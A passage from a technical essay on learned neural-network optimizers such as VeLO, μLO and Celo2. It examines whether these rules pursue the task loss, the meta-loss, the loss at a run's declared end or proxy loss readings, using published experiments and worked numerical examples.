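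Their method, ELO, has two parts. The first is a buffer that lets a new run continue from an old one. After each run, it saves the state of training at the point where the loss was lowest, just before it levelled off or diverged. The next run starts from the saved state with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise from a new network. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but a continued run can itself be continued, so training can go much further. In their tests, the furthest step reached was 5,153 when the probability was 0.1 and 91,221 when it was 0.9.

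The buffer alone made meta-training unstable, because it put the rule into difficult late stages before its updates were reliable. The second part of ELO therefore uses an expert optimizer, such as AdamW or Muon (a recent hand-written optimizer), to guide the rule. At first the expert makes all the updates to the trained network, and the meta-loss is the imitation loss mentioned in the previous section, which gives direction more weight than length:

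0.7 × (1 − cosine of the angle between the two updates) + 0.3 × (difference in their lengths)

As the meta-loss shifts towards the task loss, the method also mixes in more of the learned rule's own updates, until it uses only those.

The two parts together improved a simple rule that updates each weight separately. After 50,000 steps of training on ImageNet, a vision transformer reached 75.2% accuracy with the ELO version of the rule and 32.1% with the ordinary version. Celo2 improved only from 75.9% to 76.4%. In a separate test on a small language model, expert supervision alone improved results substantially, and adding the buffer improved them further, by a margin that grew later in the run.

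Imitation also gives meta-training some information about long runs. People use AdamW and Muon because they have worked well in complete training runs, so a rule can acquire some of their useful properties by copying single updates. But during the imitation phase, meta-training selects for resemblance to the expert. A rule that produced a better update in a different direction would score worse than one that copied the expert exactly. The later phase can correct this, but it starts from a rule that imitation has already shaped.

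In October 2026, Choi and colleagues reported the result that goes furthest beyond its meta-training horizon. They used both kinds of truncation, with runs of 160 steps and gradients that passed through only 20 steps at a time. The finished rule then trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps, while Adam still handled the embeddings and output layer. The validation loss was 3.463, against 3.810 for Adam alone with default settings. When the learned rule updated every weight, its loss was slightly worse than Adam's, at 3.889 against 3.815.

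The rule's design helps explain how 160 steps could be enough. It forms each update from averages of past gradients, and controls only the weight on each average and a scaling factor between 0 and 2 for the result. At deployment the researchers also gave it more memory, so its averages covered the whole run. With the 63-step memory from meta-training, and Adam again handling the embeddings and output layer, the loss was 3.824, a little worse than Adam's. The rule's success on long runs therefore depended partly on memory it never had during meta-training.

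### Two scores under one name

When runs are truncated, "the meta-loss" can mean the score the designers wanted to improve or the score that shaped θ. In the two-direction example, suppose the designers want a low loss after 1,000 steps but meta-train on single steps. A constant rate of about 0.175 is best for their goal, but meta-training selects 0.0198. If we say that the rule with a rate of 0.0198 pursues "its meta-loss", we therefore need to specify which score we mean.

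Training on biased one-step segments settles at a rate of 0.017, where the segments' errors balance. That rate minimizes neither the loss after the first step nor the loss after 1,000. When only one number is learned, we can always construct a score that has its minimum at this rate, but with many weights the biased updates need not be the gradient of any score. VeLO's scaled gradients created the same difficulty.

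The wanted score can still have some influence on which θ is selected. Under the previous section's proposal, a developer's aim counts only where it led to one θ rather than another. Huang and colleagues chose the buffer's probability of 0.8 partly by training a language model with 124 million parameters for about 19,000 steps and comparing validation losses. That choice changed their final θ, so performance on a long, realistic run was part of the selection. Celo2's learning-rate search also used the final performance of long runs, but only to choose the step size, which left θ unchanged.

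A learned optimizer can do well on long runs even if meta-training did not select for that. If every direction in the bowl had the same curvature and noise, the best learning rate for each single step would also be the best for the whole run, so a rule selected on one-step scores would do perfectly after 1,000 steps. The rule of Choi and colleagues did well at step 100,000, although no meta-training run went past step 160.

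## The task loss now or at the declared end of the run

θ does not specify which loss a frozen rule will lower next. The user supplies the loss for each run, and information about it reaches the rule mainly through gradients. VeLO also receives inputs based on the loss value, but not the loss function itself, so it cannot evaluate the loss at weights the run has not reached.

### One loss or any loss

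The claim that a learned optimizer pursues the task loss can mean two things. If VeLO is training a network to read handwritten digits, its target might be a low loss on those digits, or it might be a low value of whatever loss the user supplies, which here is the loss on digits. If the user then supplied a different loss, an optimizer with the first target would still pursue a low loss on the digits, while one with the second would pursue a low value of the new loss.

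Both readings predict the same updates until the user changes the loss. If the user replaces the digits with pictures of clothing halfway through the run, VeLO receives gradients of the new loss from then on. Its running averages of the gradient decay by factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 per step, so the slowest still gives 37% of its weight to the old gradients after 1,000 steps. This may pull the updates towards the old loss for a while, but the averages decay at the same rate however badly the network comes to do on digits. No input measures the loss on digits after the switch, so VeLO can't adjust its updates in response to a rise in that loss.

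VeLO can also lower losses unlike those in its meta-training. Metz and colleagues found that it reached a lower training loss on a speech-recognition model than Adam did at any of 20 settings, although no meta-training task used speech. It did worse in reinforcement learning, where a simulated four-legged robot trained by VeLO with gradients from evolution strategies learned only to stand still. VeLO failed to lower the supplied loss in that case, but there was no sign that it was lowering some other loss instead.

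### Replacing a loss with its negative

The distinction is clearer if ℓ is replaced with −ℓ in every input, which reverses the sign of the gradients and the loss readings. Suppose a network has one weight, φ, which starts at 1, and its loss is ½(φ − 2)². Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance from 2 by 0.9 at each step, so the distance falls from 1 to 0.35 in ten steps. With the negated loss, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, so it grows to 2.59 in ten steps.

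Adam's first step would also reverse exactly, since it divides an average of the gradients by the root of an average of their squares, and only the first average changes sign. VeLO's steps might not reverse exactly, because it computes them with a small neural network that need not respond symmetrically to g and −g. But −ℓ is just another loss, so one would still expect VeLO to move the weights towards lower values of it. For a classifier, that means making it confidently wrong. VeLO might do this badly, because the usual classification loss has no upper limit, so its negative has no lower limit, unlike an ordinary training loss.

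If VeLO were pursuing ℓ itself and received gradients of −ℓ, it would have to detect the wrong sign and reverse them. It might be able to detect this, because an ordinary loss flattens out near its minimum, while a negated one may fall faster and faster. But meta-training scored VeLO on the loss it was given, so a rule that could detect a reversed sign had no advantage. VeLO would therefore be expected to lower −ℓ, which would support "whatever loss the user supplies" over "this particular loss" as its objective. This result would not show whether VeLO pursues the task loss or the meta-loss, since a rule selected for low final losses on supplied tasks should also lower −ℓ.

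### Weight decay as part of the supplied loss

Something similar to a change of loss happened in practice. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO on a language model with 100 million parameters, many runs diverged. The weights grew, and the network's internal activations grew with them until they exceeded the available numerical precision. The usual remedy is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. AdamW does this by shrinking the weights directly. Metz and colleagues instead added a penalty on the size of the weights to the loss. In the standard form of such a penalty, the supplied loss and its gradient become:

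ℓ(φ) + (λ/2)‖φ‖²  and  ∇ℓ(φ) + λφ

With λ = 10⁻⁶, training became stable. VeLO then beat a hand-written optimizer, Adafactor with a tuned learning rate, at small batch sizes but not at very large ones. The developers had changed what VeLO was lowering by changing its gradients, without changing θ.

A rule that pursues any supplied loss would be expected to do this, but the result is weak evidence against a rule that pursues the original loss. The penalty also stopped the original loss from diverging, so shrinking the weights would have helped reduce that loss too. A better test would use a penalty large enough to ruin the language model. A rule that pursues the supplied loss would then shrink the weights even though this made the model worse.

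### Lower loss now or low loss at the end

Supplying a loss does not specify when that loss should be low. The target could be a lower loss at the next step or a low loss at step T, the last step of the run. These targets can conflict, as in the two-direction bowl from the previous section, where cutting the learning rate removes noise in the steep direction but slows progress in the flat one. The table shows the effect of making the cut at two different times.

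| Rate cut from 0.2 to 0.02 | Loss at step 800 | Loss at step 900 | Loss at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at step 800 | 0.076 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| at step 900 | 0.076 | 0.069 | 0.019 |

The early cut is much better if the run stops at step 900, but the late cut is better at step 1,000. With the late cut, the run looks almost stalled until its loss drops by nearly three-quarters in the last 100 steps.

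VeLO's training loss often falls rapidly near the declared end of a run. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network for various numbers of steps between 1,000 and 10,000, and the rapid fall came near the end whatever the length of the run. A rule pursuing a lower loss now would have no reason to delay that fall until an end point the user chose. On some easy tasks, where many optimizers bring the training loss close to zero, VeLO appears slow until the very end. Metz and colleagues attribute this to a meta-loss that did not reward early progress.

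Incompetence could explain a plateau or a rise in the loss in the middle of a run, since a poor optimizer also stalls. It is a much worse explanation of a fall whose timing changes with the declared end. The sizes of VeLO's steps are also evidence against this explanation. In two runs that Metz and colleagues examined closely, the steps grew rapidly, shrank rapidly, grew slowly for much of the run and then shrank again near the end. The researchers had not seen the slow growth in any earlier method.

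### How the horizon reaches VeLO

The number of steps, T, is the only setting that VeLO's user has to choose. At step t, the code turns t and T into nine inputs for the upper-level network:

tanh(10(t/T − s)),  with a different s for each, from 0.03 to 1.1

Each input changes smoothly from −1 to +1 as the run passes that input's fraction s. The values of s are closest together near the start and end of the run. The table gives six of the inputs for a run declared as 10,000 steps.

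| Step | s = 0.1 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.9 | s = 1.0 | s = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.76 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.76 | −0.96 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 | −0.76 |
| 15,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The inputs for s = 0.9 and s = 1.0 hardly change until the last third of the run, so they contain the information needed to time a late fall. In the bottom row, the run is well past its declared end, and VeLO never received that row's combination of input values in meta-training.

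Suppose the user declares 10,000 steps but stops at 5,000. Every update up to that point is the same as in a run that continues to 10,000, because the decision to stop is not an input. The user gets a network from before the late fall in loss. If the user had declared 5,000 steps, the inputs at step 5,000 would have been those in the row for step 10,000, and the loss would already have fallen.

A rule that competently pursued a lower loss now would produce about the same network in both cases, while one that pursued low loss at the declared end would produce different networks. The experiment cannot distinguish pursuing low loss at the declared end from pursuing low loss at the actual end. A rule that pursued the actual final loss, but had no information about when the run would end except the declared number, would also act as if 5,000 steps remained. Separating the two targets would require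 giving the rule other evidence about when the run would end, and meta-training it with declared numbers that were sometimes wrong.

### The declared number as a setting to tune

Rezk and colleagues argue that VeLO is not free of hyperparameters, because the declared number of steps needs tuning for each problem. They compared declaring the full number of steps that fitted a time limit with declaring 75% of it. VeLO reached two training targets with one setting but not the other. On all four tasks for which they recorded final losses, the full number gave the lower training loss. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, the training loss was 0.086 with the full number and 0.145 with the shorter setting. But the shorter setting had the lower validation loss there, at 1.38 against 1.54, and reached the validation target about 6% sooner. The best number to declare therefore depends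 on whether the user wants a low training loss, good performance on new data or a quick result.

These final losses are weak evidence about VeLO's target, because the longer runs had a third more steps and almost any sensible optimizer would reach a lower training loss with them. The timing is more informative. In a separate test on a chemistry dataset, with 80,000 steps declared, VeLO reached the training target at step 71,649. Adam reached it at step 47,419, but Rezk and colleagues had set Adam's learning-rate schedule to finish after roughly 60,000 steps, so each optimizer reached the target in the last quarter of its own schedule.

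Rezk and colleagues also found that VeLO did not consistently beat hand-written optimizers with default settings. *PyLO* (Janson, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) later reported more favourable results for VeLO against a tuned Adam whose learning rate followed a cosine curve. After 150,000 steps on ImageNet, VeLO reached about 78.4% accuracy and Adam reached 77.2%. On a language model with 355 million parameters, the final losses were 2.89 for VeLO and 2.91 for Adam. These results are evidence against the criticism of VeLO's performance, but they don't address the criticism about tuning the step count.

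### Very long runs

VeLO was meta-trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps, and it falls behind other optimizers on runs near or beyond that length. Metz and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts the energies of crystals. VeLO trained it far more effectively than a tuned baseline did on runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but at 200,000 steps or more it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

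An optimizer that competently pursued low final loss would not do worse when given more steps, because it could follow its 150,000-step schedule and then make almost no changes. One could say that VeLO still pursues low task loss on long runs but does so incompetently, or that its target is different there.

An experiment on an earlier version of VeLO favors incompetence, rather than a different objective, as the explanation for its instability on long runs. Its meta-training runs had at most 20,000 steps, and it was unstable on some tasks when Metz and colleagues tried up to 100,000. They then averaged the gradients from every ten steps and applied VeLO once to each average. This reduced a 100,000-step run to 10,000 updates, well within the range of meta-training, and training became more stable and reached lower losses. The averaging changed neither the supplied loss nor θ. Later meta-training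 on longer runs also fixed the instability, but this is weaker evidence because it changed θ, and so might have changed VeLO's objective as well as its skill.

One can still fit the results with a target such as "low final loss, provided the run has no more than 20,000 steps". But this proviso only restates where VeLO works, and incompetence already explains why it fails elsewhere. Huang and colleagues describe how the failure can build up. If eₙ is the error in the update at step n, then by step m the trained network's weights differ from their ideal values φ*ₘ by roughly:

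φₘ − φ*ₘ ≈ Σₙ Cₙ,ₘ eₙ

The factor Cₙ,ₘ measures how much of the error at step n remains at step m, and the sum covers every earlier step. A rule can therefore make tolerable updates early and still leave the network in a state where its later updates fail.

Other learned optimizers also differ in how well they perform on long runs. *Celo* compares its own rule with a small version of VeLO, both meta-trained on runs of 5,000 steps and tested on runs of 10,000. On average performance across tasks, where higher is better, Celo scored 1.85 and the small VeLO 0.34. Janson and colleagues found a more extreme failure in μLO, which had a meta-training horizon of 1,000 steps and diverged after 65,000 steps on the ImageNet task. Multiplying its updates by a cosine schedule kept it stable for all 150,000 steps, and it reached 71% accuracy, so badly sized steps were at least part of the problem.

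μLO's divergence on its own is ambiguous. A rule that pursued low loss only over the first 1,000 steps would have no stake in step 65,000, and one that pursued low loss throughout might simply be unable to achieve it. The success of the external schedule is compatible with both.

### Extending a finished run

Users often want to continue training a network after a run ends. Metz and colleagues tried four ways to do this with VeLO. In their main example, VeLO trained an image classifier for 8,000 steps and then for another 12,000. The methods differ in the fraction t/T that VeLO receives and in whether it keeps its memory, meaning the running averages and the LSTM's state.

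| Method | Memory | t/T when the extension starts | t/T when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive continue | kept | 1 | 2.5 |
| Full reset | cleared | 0 | 1 |
| Reset steps | kept | 0 | 1 |
| Increase steps | kept | 0.4 | 1 |

They then compared the methods on 620 tasks, training for 20,000 steps in total on each, with the break at a random point that was halfway on average. Naive continue gave the highest final loss in 52% of the experiments, and in the examples they looked at, its loss tended to drift slowly upwards. Full reset was the second worst, often causing a large spike in the loss followed by a slow and partial recovery. Increase steps was the best of the four in 49% of the experiments, and reset steps in 25%. An uninterrupted run of 20,000 steps beat increase steps only 54% of the time.

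If VeLO were competently pursuing a lower loss now, it would avoid the spike after a full reset. If it were pursuing a low loss at the declared end, it could accept a spike that led to a lower final loss, but these spikes generally did not. Incompetence is the better explanation. With both full reset and reset steps, VeLO starts from the same network, with the same supplied loss and declared end. Only the memory differs, so a difference in target cannot explain the difference in results. A full reset combines a trained network with the empty memory of a new run, and VeLO never started from that combination in meta-training, where every run began with random weights.

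Naive continue is less informative. A target of "low loss at step T" does not specify what updates to make after step T, so the upward drift fits a rule with that target. But it also fits a rule that cannot handle the unfamiliar inputs in the bottom row of the horizon table.

The same problem appears when VeLO takes over from another optimizer. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then with VeLO for 12,000. The loss spiked immediately after the switch but ended lower than if Adam had continued, so the spike alone is no evidence against a target of low final loss. However, VeLO reached an even lower loss in 12,000 steps from random weights, without Adam's earlier training. That result is hard to explain by any target that includes the task loss, unless VeLO was also bad at pursuing that target. One likely cause is that VeLO begins every run with rapidly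 growing steps, which may suit a random network but can undo a trained network's progress.

### What SGD and Adam already do

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient of each small batch, also descends whatever loss the user supplies. It would follow the negated loss, the weight penalty and the switch from digits to clothing. If following a supplied loss is enough to have that loss as a target, SGD has one too, even though its update just multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. But SGD with a constant learning rate has no input for the planned length of the run. Its first 5,000 updates are the same whether the user plans to stop there or at 10,000.

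Adam with a cosine schedule does depend on the horizon, T. Apart from a short warm-up, its learning rate at step t is its peak value multiplied by ½(1 + cos(πt/T)). Stopping a 10,000-step run at 5,000 gives an unfinished result with Adam as well, because the learning rate is still 50% of its peak. At nine-tenths of the run, it is 2.4%. This decline can also cause a late fall in the loss, for the same reason as the late cut in the bowl example.

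Metz and colleagues found that VeLO's step sizes could vary by up to six orders of magnitude between the tensors of one network, while those of Adam and of SGD with momentum were relatively consistent across tensors and over time. VeLO also took smaller steps on wider language models, an adjustment that people usually make by hand. Janson and colleagues found that adding a cosine schedule to VeLO made little difference, which suggests that VeLO's own schedule already provides most of the benefit.

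These adjustments make VeLO better at reaching a low final loss on many tasks without tuning, but they are differences of degree. Anyone who takes the late fall as a sign that VeLO has a target must either say that Adam with a cosine schedule has the same target or explain why it matters that meta-training, rather than a person, produced VeLO's schedule.

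## Loss readings as signals of progress

A cosine schedule lowers Adam's learning rate at the same pace whether training is going well or badly. VeLO can respond to how training is going because its user supplies the current loss along with the gradients at every step. VeLO converts the loss into a set of readings, which are near −1 while the loss is falling. If the proxy candidate is right, VeLO aims to keep these readings low, and a low task loss follows only because the two went together in meta-training.

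### From losses to readings

VeLO keeps moving averages of the loss over ten timescales, along with a running minimum. It compares pairs of timescales to produce readings that do not depend on the size of the loss. Metz and colleagues explain that −1 roughly means a falling loss, 0 means no change and 1 means divergence, and they leave the exact formula to their code. The formula below is only an illustration that fits their description:

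reading = (S − m) / (L − m) − 1, limited to the range from −1 to +1

S and L are moving averages of the loss, S over a short timescale and L over a longer one, and m is the lowest value S has reached so far. While the loss falls, S equals m and the reading is −1. When a noisy loss has been level for a long time, S and L are about equal and the reading is close to 0. When the loss rises, S rises sooner than L and the reading becomes positive.

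Suppose S and L are running averages of the loss that both start at 8, and each new loss has a weight of one half in S and one tenth in L. The loss falls to 2 on a lucky batch at step 3, is 4 from step 4 to step 54, and then rises to 5.

| Step | Loss | S | m | L | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.80 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 7.42 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 6.88 | −1 |
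| 4 | 4 | 3.88 | 3.75 | 6.59 | −0.96 |
| 54 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.75 | 4.01 | −0.05 |
| 55 | 5 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 4.11 | +1 |

The loss is lower at step 55 than at step 1, yet the reading is +1 instead of −1. Multiplying every loss by 1,000, or adding 100 to each, would not change the readings, because S, m and L would all change in the same way. This helps a rule that has to work on tasks whose losses come in different units. But the readings reflect only the trend of the loss and not its level, so a nearly perfect network and one that has barely started to learn can produce the same readings.

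Metz and colleagues plotted four of the readings from a run in which a learned optimizer trained a small recurrent language model. The reading with the shortest timescale was so noisy around 0 that it barely indicated whether the loss was falling. One with a longer timescale was negative until about step 5,000, when the loss levelled off. One of the longest stayed near −1 throughout. Because the readings can differ in this way, the proxy candidate is incomplete until someone specifies which of them VeLO is supposed to keep low. If it were the one that stayed near −1, VeLO would have had almost nothing to improve in that run.

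Other learned optimizers use different formulas. The code that amoudgl published for *Learning to Optimize with Recurrent Hierarchical Transformers* (2023) subtracts a running average from the loss, divides by a running standard deviation, and limits the result to between −5 and 5. This reading also does not depend on the level of the loss. If the loss falls steadily without noise, the reading settles at about −1, however slow the fall, because the gap between the loss and its average grows in proportion to the standard deviation.

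### How a reading can change an update

VeLO's readings go to the LSTM and not to the tiny networks that handle individual weights. Janson and colleagues list the inputs of those tiny networks, and all of them are gradient statistics or the value of the weight itself. A reading can therefore affect an update only through the LSTM's outputs, which are the scaling number c and the coefficients that mix the stored matrices. Metz and colleagues give the change to a weight as:

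Δp = 0.001 · d · exp(0.001c) · ‖p‖

Here d is the tiny network's output for that weight and ‖p‖ is the norm of the whole tensor. The exponential is always positive, so c can lengthen or shorten a step but cannot reverse it. The mixing coefficients can reverse a step, because they alter the tiny network that computes d.

### A slow fall and a fast one

Low readings and low loss can conflict even when nobody tampers with the inputs. Suppose one run lowers the loss steadily from 8 to 7 over 1,000 steps, and another lowers it from 8 to 2 in the first 100 steps and then levels off. With a little noise between batches, a reading with a suitable timescale stays near −1 throughout the slow run but drifts towards 0 in the fast run once the loss is level. A rule that pursued low readings over the whole run would favour the slow run, even though that run ends with a much higher loss.

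VeLO, however, makes fast progress. On about half of the 83 benchmark tasks, it reached a loss in 10,000 steps that a tuned Adam would need more than 40,000 steps to match. A defender of the proxy candidate can reply that, among rules that keep their readings low, meta-training would have selected one that makes fast progress and discarded any that makes slow progress. That is possible, but then the proxy does not explain VeLO's speed, since slow progress would have satisfied it equally well.

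VeLO's late fall in loss is also hard to explain if VeLO is pursuing the proxy. If it were competently keeping its readings low at every step, the loss would fall more evenly over the run. The proxy could instead be low readings at the end of the run, but a rule that pursued only those would still not favor a final loss of 2 over a final loss of 7 if the loss was falling at the end in both cases.

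These arguments count against the idea that the loss readings are VeLO's only target. They do not show whether VeLO would respond to a false reading the same way it responds to a true one.

### The swapped-loss experiment

Metz and colleagues suspected that VeLO used its loss inputs to detect divergence and adjust its step sizes. To test this, they trained an image classifier with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. They gave VeLO the training loss in one run, as usual, and the validation loss, measured on images outside the training set, in another. Both runs used gradients from the training loss.

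When VeLO received the training loss as input, it kept lowering that loss even as the network overfitted and its validation loss got worse. When VeLO received the validation loss instead, the curves looked similar until overfitting began. VeLO then took smaller steps, and the network seemed to overfit less. Metz and colleagues believe the smaller steps slowed learning, and therefore overfitting. The result surprised them because VeLO's meta-training had not involved validation loss.

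By contrast, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave an earlier learned optimizer the validation loss so that it could limit overfitting automatically. VeLO did not receive the validation loss in meta-training, so its response to validation readings must be a side effect of how it learned to respond to the training loss.

In meta-training, a rising training loss often meant that the steps were too long. For example, if a network has one weight, φ, and a loss of ½φ², a learning rate of 2.1 makes each step of gradient descent multiply φ by −1.1, so the loss grows by 21% per step. Halving the learning rate to 1.05 changes the factor to −0.05, and the loss almost disappears in one step. The gradient points the right way in both cases. Overfitting is different because the direction that lowers the training loss has begun to raise the validation loss. Shorter steps delay the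 damage but do not undo it, which fits what happened in the experiment.

The researchers changed only the loss value that VeLO received, so the experiment is good evidence that the readings affect its step sizes. But they used a single task, and the effect could be weaker or absent on others. The experiment also doesn't show whether VeLO was pursuing the readings.

### Target, evidence or reflex

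The result has at least three possible explanations. VeLO may pursue low readings (the target explanation). It may pursue a low training loss and use the readings as evidence of how training is going (the evidence explanation). Or it may have no target, only a fixed response from meta-training that shortens its steps when the readings rise (the reflex explanation).

Under the target explanation, taking smaller steps was sensible, because short enough steps stop the validation loss from rising and bring the readings from +1 back towards 0. VeLO could hardly have brought them back to −1, because it had no gradient of the validation loss to follow. Its failure to reverse the overfitting is therefore not evidence against this explanation.

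Under the evidence explanation, the smaller steps were a mistake, because VeLO responded as if the training loss were rising when it was still falling. VeLO had some information that could have revealed the mistake. When steps are too long, successive gradients often reverse direction, as in the one-weight example, and VeLO's running averages of the gradient would reflect this. The gradients need not reverse during overfitting, so a rule that made good use of all its inputs might have ignored the loss readings. Meta-training never rewarded ignoring them, because there the readings always came from the same loss as the gradients.

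The reflex explanation assumes the least. It requires only a connection in the LSTM from high loss readings to short steps, which meta-training would have favoured because it usually helped. But such a connection could also be part of a system that pursues the training loss, so finding one would not rule out the evidence explanation.

The swap is like holding a candle under a thermostat's sensor, but it is less decisive because the sensor is the thermostat's only input, whereas VeLO also receives gradients. The validation readings shortened VeLO's steps, but those steps still followed gradient statistics from the training loss.

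Three more tests could help separate the explanations. The researchers could hold every reading at −1 to fake a steady fall in the loss, hold every reading at 0, or make the readings disagree with the gradients. They could create a strong disagreement by computing the readings from −ℓ and the gradients from ℓ, so that good progress would produce readings near +1. The negated-loss test in the previous section instead changed the sign of ℓ in every input.

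| Test | If the readings are the target | If they are evidence about the task loss | If they trigger a reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held at −1 while the true loss rises | VeLO has no reason to correct the rise | VeLO corrects the rise if the gradients reveal it, perhaps late | Steps stay at the length that usually goes with a falling loss |
| Frozen at 0 | No update helps, so there is no clear prediction | VeLO relies on gradients and the step count, and trains somewhat worse | Steps stay at the length that usually goes with a level loss |
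| Computed from −ℓ | VeLO stops or moves uphill on ℓ, if it can | VeLO gives the readings less weight as the gradients continue to show progress | Steps shorten whenever ℓ falls and lengthen again when it levels off |

Computing the readings from −ℓ would be the most informative of these tests. Pursuing low readings would then favor raising the training loss, and such a rise would be hard to explain as a reflex that only shortens steps. The evidence explanation predicts that VeLO will learn to discount the readings during the run, which it could do only through the LSTM's memory, since θ is frozen. Failure to discount them would be weak evidence against the explanation, because meta-training never included false readings.

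Faking or freezing the loss readings is less useful for telling whether a learned optimizer uses them as evidence of progress or only has a fixed response to them. In both tests, the two kinds of rule might take the same steps. The gradients would also continue to affect the updates in either case.

Metz and colleagues ran only a mild version of the disagreement test, with validation readings on one task. Neither they nor Janson and colleagues report a run with faked readings, frozen readings or readings computed from −ℓ. Such runs would need little new code. The *Optimizers* page of PyLO, a software library for learned optimizers, lists the loss as a required argument for each step of VeLO, so a researcher could pass a steadily falling series of made-up numbers. Fixing the readings directly would be a safer way to freeze them than passing a constant loss, which would make S, m and L in the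 illustrative formula equal and leave the reading undefined.

Loss readings may also mislead in reinforcement learning, though the evidence is less controlled. *Celo2* (Moudgil and colleagues) trained networks to play Atari games with PPO, a standard method whose loss depends on data from the latest version of the player. This loss does not have to fall as the player improves, so VeLO's readings can stop reflecting progress. VeLO levelled off at much lower scores than AdamW, while Celo2 performed about as well as AdamW. Misleading readings could have contributed to VeLO's low scores, but so could the noisy gradients and the unfamiliar task. Celo2 also differed from VeLO in leaving its step size to the user. Repeating the VeLO runs with the readings frozen would help to show how much they mattered.

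### Learned optimizers that receive no loss

Some learned optimizers have no loss readings to pursue, such as small_fc_lopt, a small network that computes the update for each weight separately. Of the 39 inputs that Janson and colleagues list for it, 26 are running averages of gradients or quantities derived from them, 11 depend only on the step count, and the other two are the weight and its current gradient. PyLO accepts the loss as an optional argument for this rule, but replacing it with the validation loss would leave the updates unchanged.

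μLO, which diverged less than halfway through the ImageNet run in the previous section, has the same architecture and also receives no loss. Before diverging, it reached 62% validation accuracy on ImageNet. In a separate run it trained a language model with 355 million parameters to a final loss of 3.18, against 2.89 for VeLO. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 possible tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so μLO removed most of the loss that VeLO did, without any reading of it.

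The rule that Choi and colleagues designed also receives neither the training loss nor the held-out loss that meta-training used to score it. For each stored average of past gradients, its inputs include a histogram and statistics such as the scale of the average and the number of weights it covers. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, a vision transformer finished with 31.7% test accuracy under this rule and 28.0% under Adam with default settings.

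Celo2 is harder to classify because it omits training-progress features, but its published algorithm still passes the current loss to the function that updates the running averages. Whichever way it is classified, small_fc_lopt, μLO and the rule of Choi and colleagues are enough to show that loss readings cannot be the target of learned optimizers in general. At most, they are the target of VeLO and other rules that receive them.

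A rule without loss readings could still estimate its progress from the gradients. For a small update Δφ, the change in the loss is approximately the sum of each weight's gradient multiplied by its change:

ℓ(φ + Δφ) − ℓ(φ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δφᵢ

A rule that computed this sum would have its own progress signal, and it might pursue that signal instead of the loss. But small_fc_lopt cannot compute the sum. It processes each weight separately, and the only information it combines across weights is averages of squared quantities, which do not include the products gᵢΔφᵢ.

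## Rules scored on something other than the task loss

VeLO's meta-loss and task loss are both training losses, which makes them hard to tell apart. Researchers have also built update rules whose meta-loss and task loss are different kinds of quantity, and one rule that has no task loss.

| Update rule | Information about success during a run | Score in meta-training |
|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Gradients and readings of the training loss | Final training loss |
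| Image-classifier optimizer | Gradients of the training loss | Average validation loss |
| General-purpose optimizer from 2020 | Gradients of the training loss, readings of the training and validation losses | Average validation loss, on separate data |
| Unsupervised rule | None | How well a simple classifier can use the network's features |
| DiscoRL | Rewards | Rewards that the agents earn |

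Saying that a rule pursues its meta-loss should mean more than that the meta-loss shaped it. A rule that was only shaped by the meta-loss should keep making the kind of updates that worked in meta-training, while a rule that also pursues it should change its updates when the usual ones stop improving that score, at least where its inputs reveal the problem.

### Training gradients and a validation score

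In *Understanding and correcting pathologies*, Metz and colleagues meta-trained one optimizer architecture under two scores. The optimizer had about 1,000 parameters and updated each weight separately. It trained a small convolutional network for 10,000 steps to sort images into ten classes. One version was scored on the average training loss over the run, and the other on the average validation loss. Both versions received the gradients of the training loss, running averages of those gradients, the value of the weight and the step number, but not the value of any loss.

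The researchers then tested both versions on image classes held out of meta-training. The version scored on training loss lowered that loss faster than well-tuned standard optimizers, but the resulting networks did poorly on test images. The version scored on validation loss reached a lower test loss than the standard optimizers. The two versions had the same architecture, inputs and tasks, so the choice of score probably caused the difference.

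The validation-scored version seems to sacrifice training loss. In a related experiment with a slightly different image network, Metz and colleagues let such an optimizer run for 100,000 steps, ten times as long as in meta-training. It never fully minimized the training loss, and the test loss stayed steady instead of rising from overfitting. The training-scored version brought its training loss close to zero with the same architecture, so a lack of capacity is not the obvious explanation for the remaining loss.

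A small example shows how a rule can improve validation loss without any information about it. Suppose the trained network has one weight, φ, which starts at 0. The validation loss is ½(φ − c)² and the training loss is ½(φ − m)², where m differs from c because the training set is small. Across tasks, c has mean 0 and variance 1, and the error m − c is independent of c, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. If the rule moves the weight to θm, the average losses are:

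validation loss = ½[(1 − θ)² + 0.25θ²]

training loss = ½ × 1.25(1 − θ)²

The training loss is lowest at θ = 1 and the validation loss at θ = 0.8. Meta-training on validation loss would therefore select a rule that stops four-fifths of the way to m. Stopping there leaves an average training loss of 0.025 but lowers the average validation loss from 0.125 to 0.1.

The point 0.8m is also the exact minimum of the training loss plus a penalty of 0.125φ². We could therefore say either that the rule pursues low validation loss or that it pursues low training loss with a penalty on large weights. Replacing the validation images with unrelated ones would change the validation loss but not the penalized training loss. It also wouldn't change the rule's updates, because the rule receives nothing computed from those images.

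A system may be able to pursue something it cannot observe by relying on what is usually true. In this example, though, the penalty already predicts every update that this description would. The validation score does explain the size of the penalty, which depends on the variance of the error in m. But that explains how θ got its value, and it requires only that the score shaped the rule.

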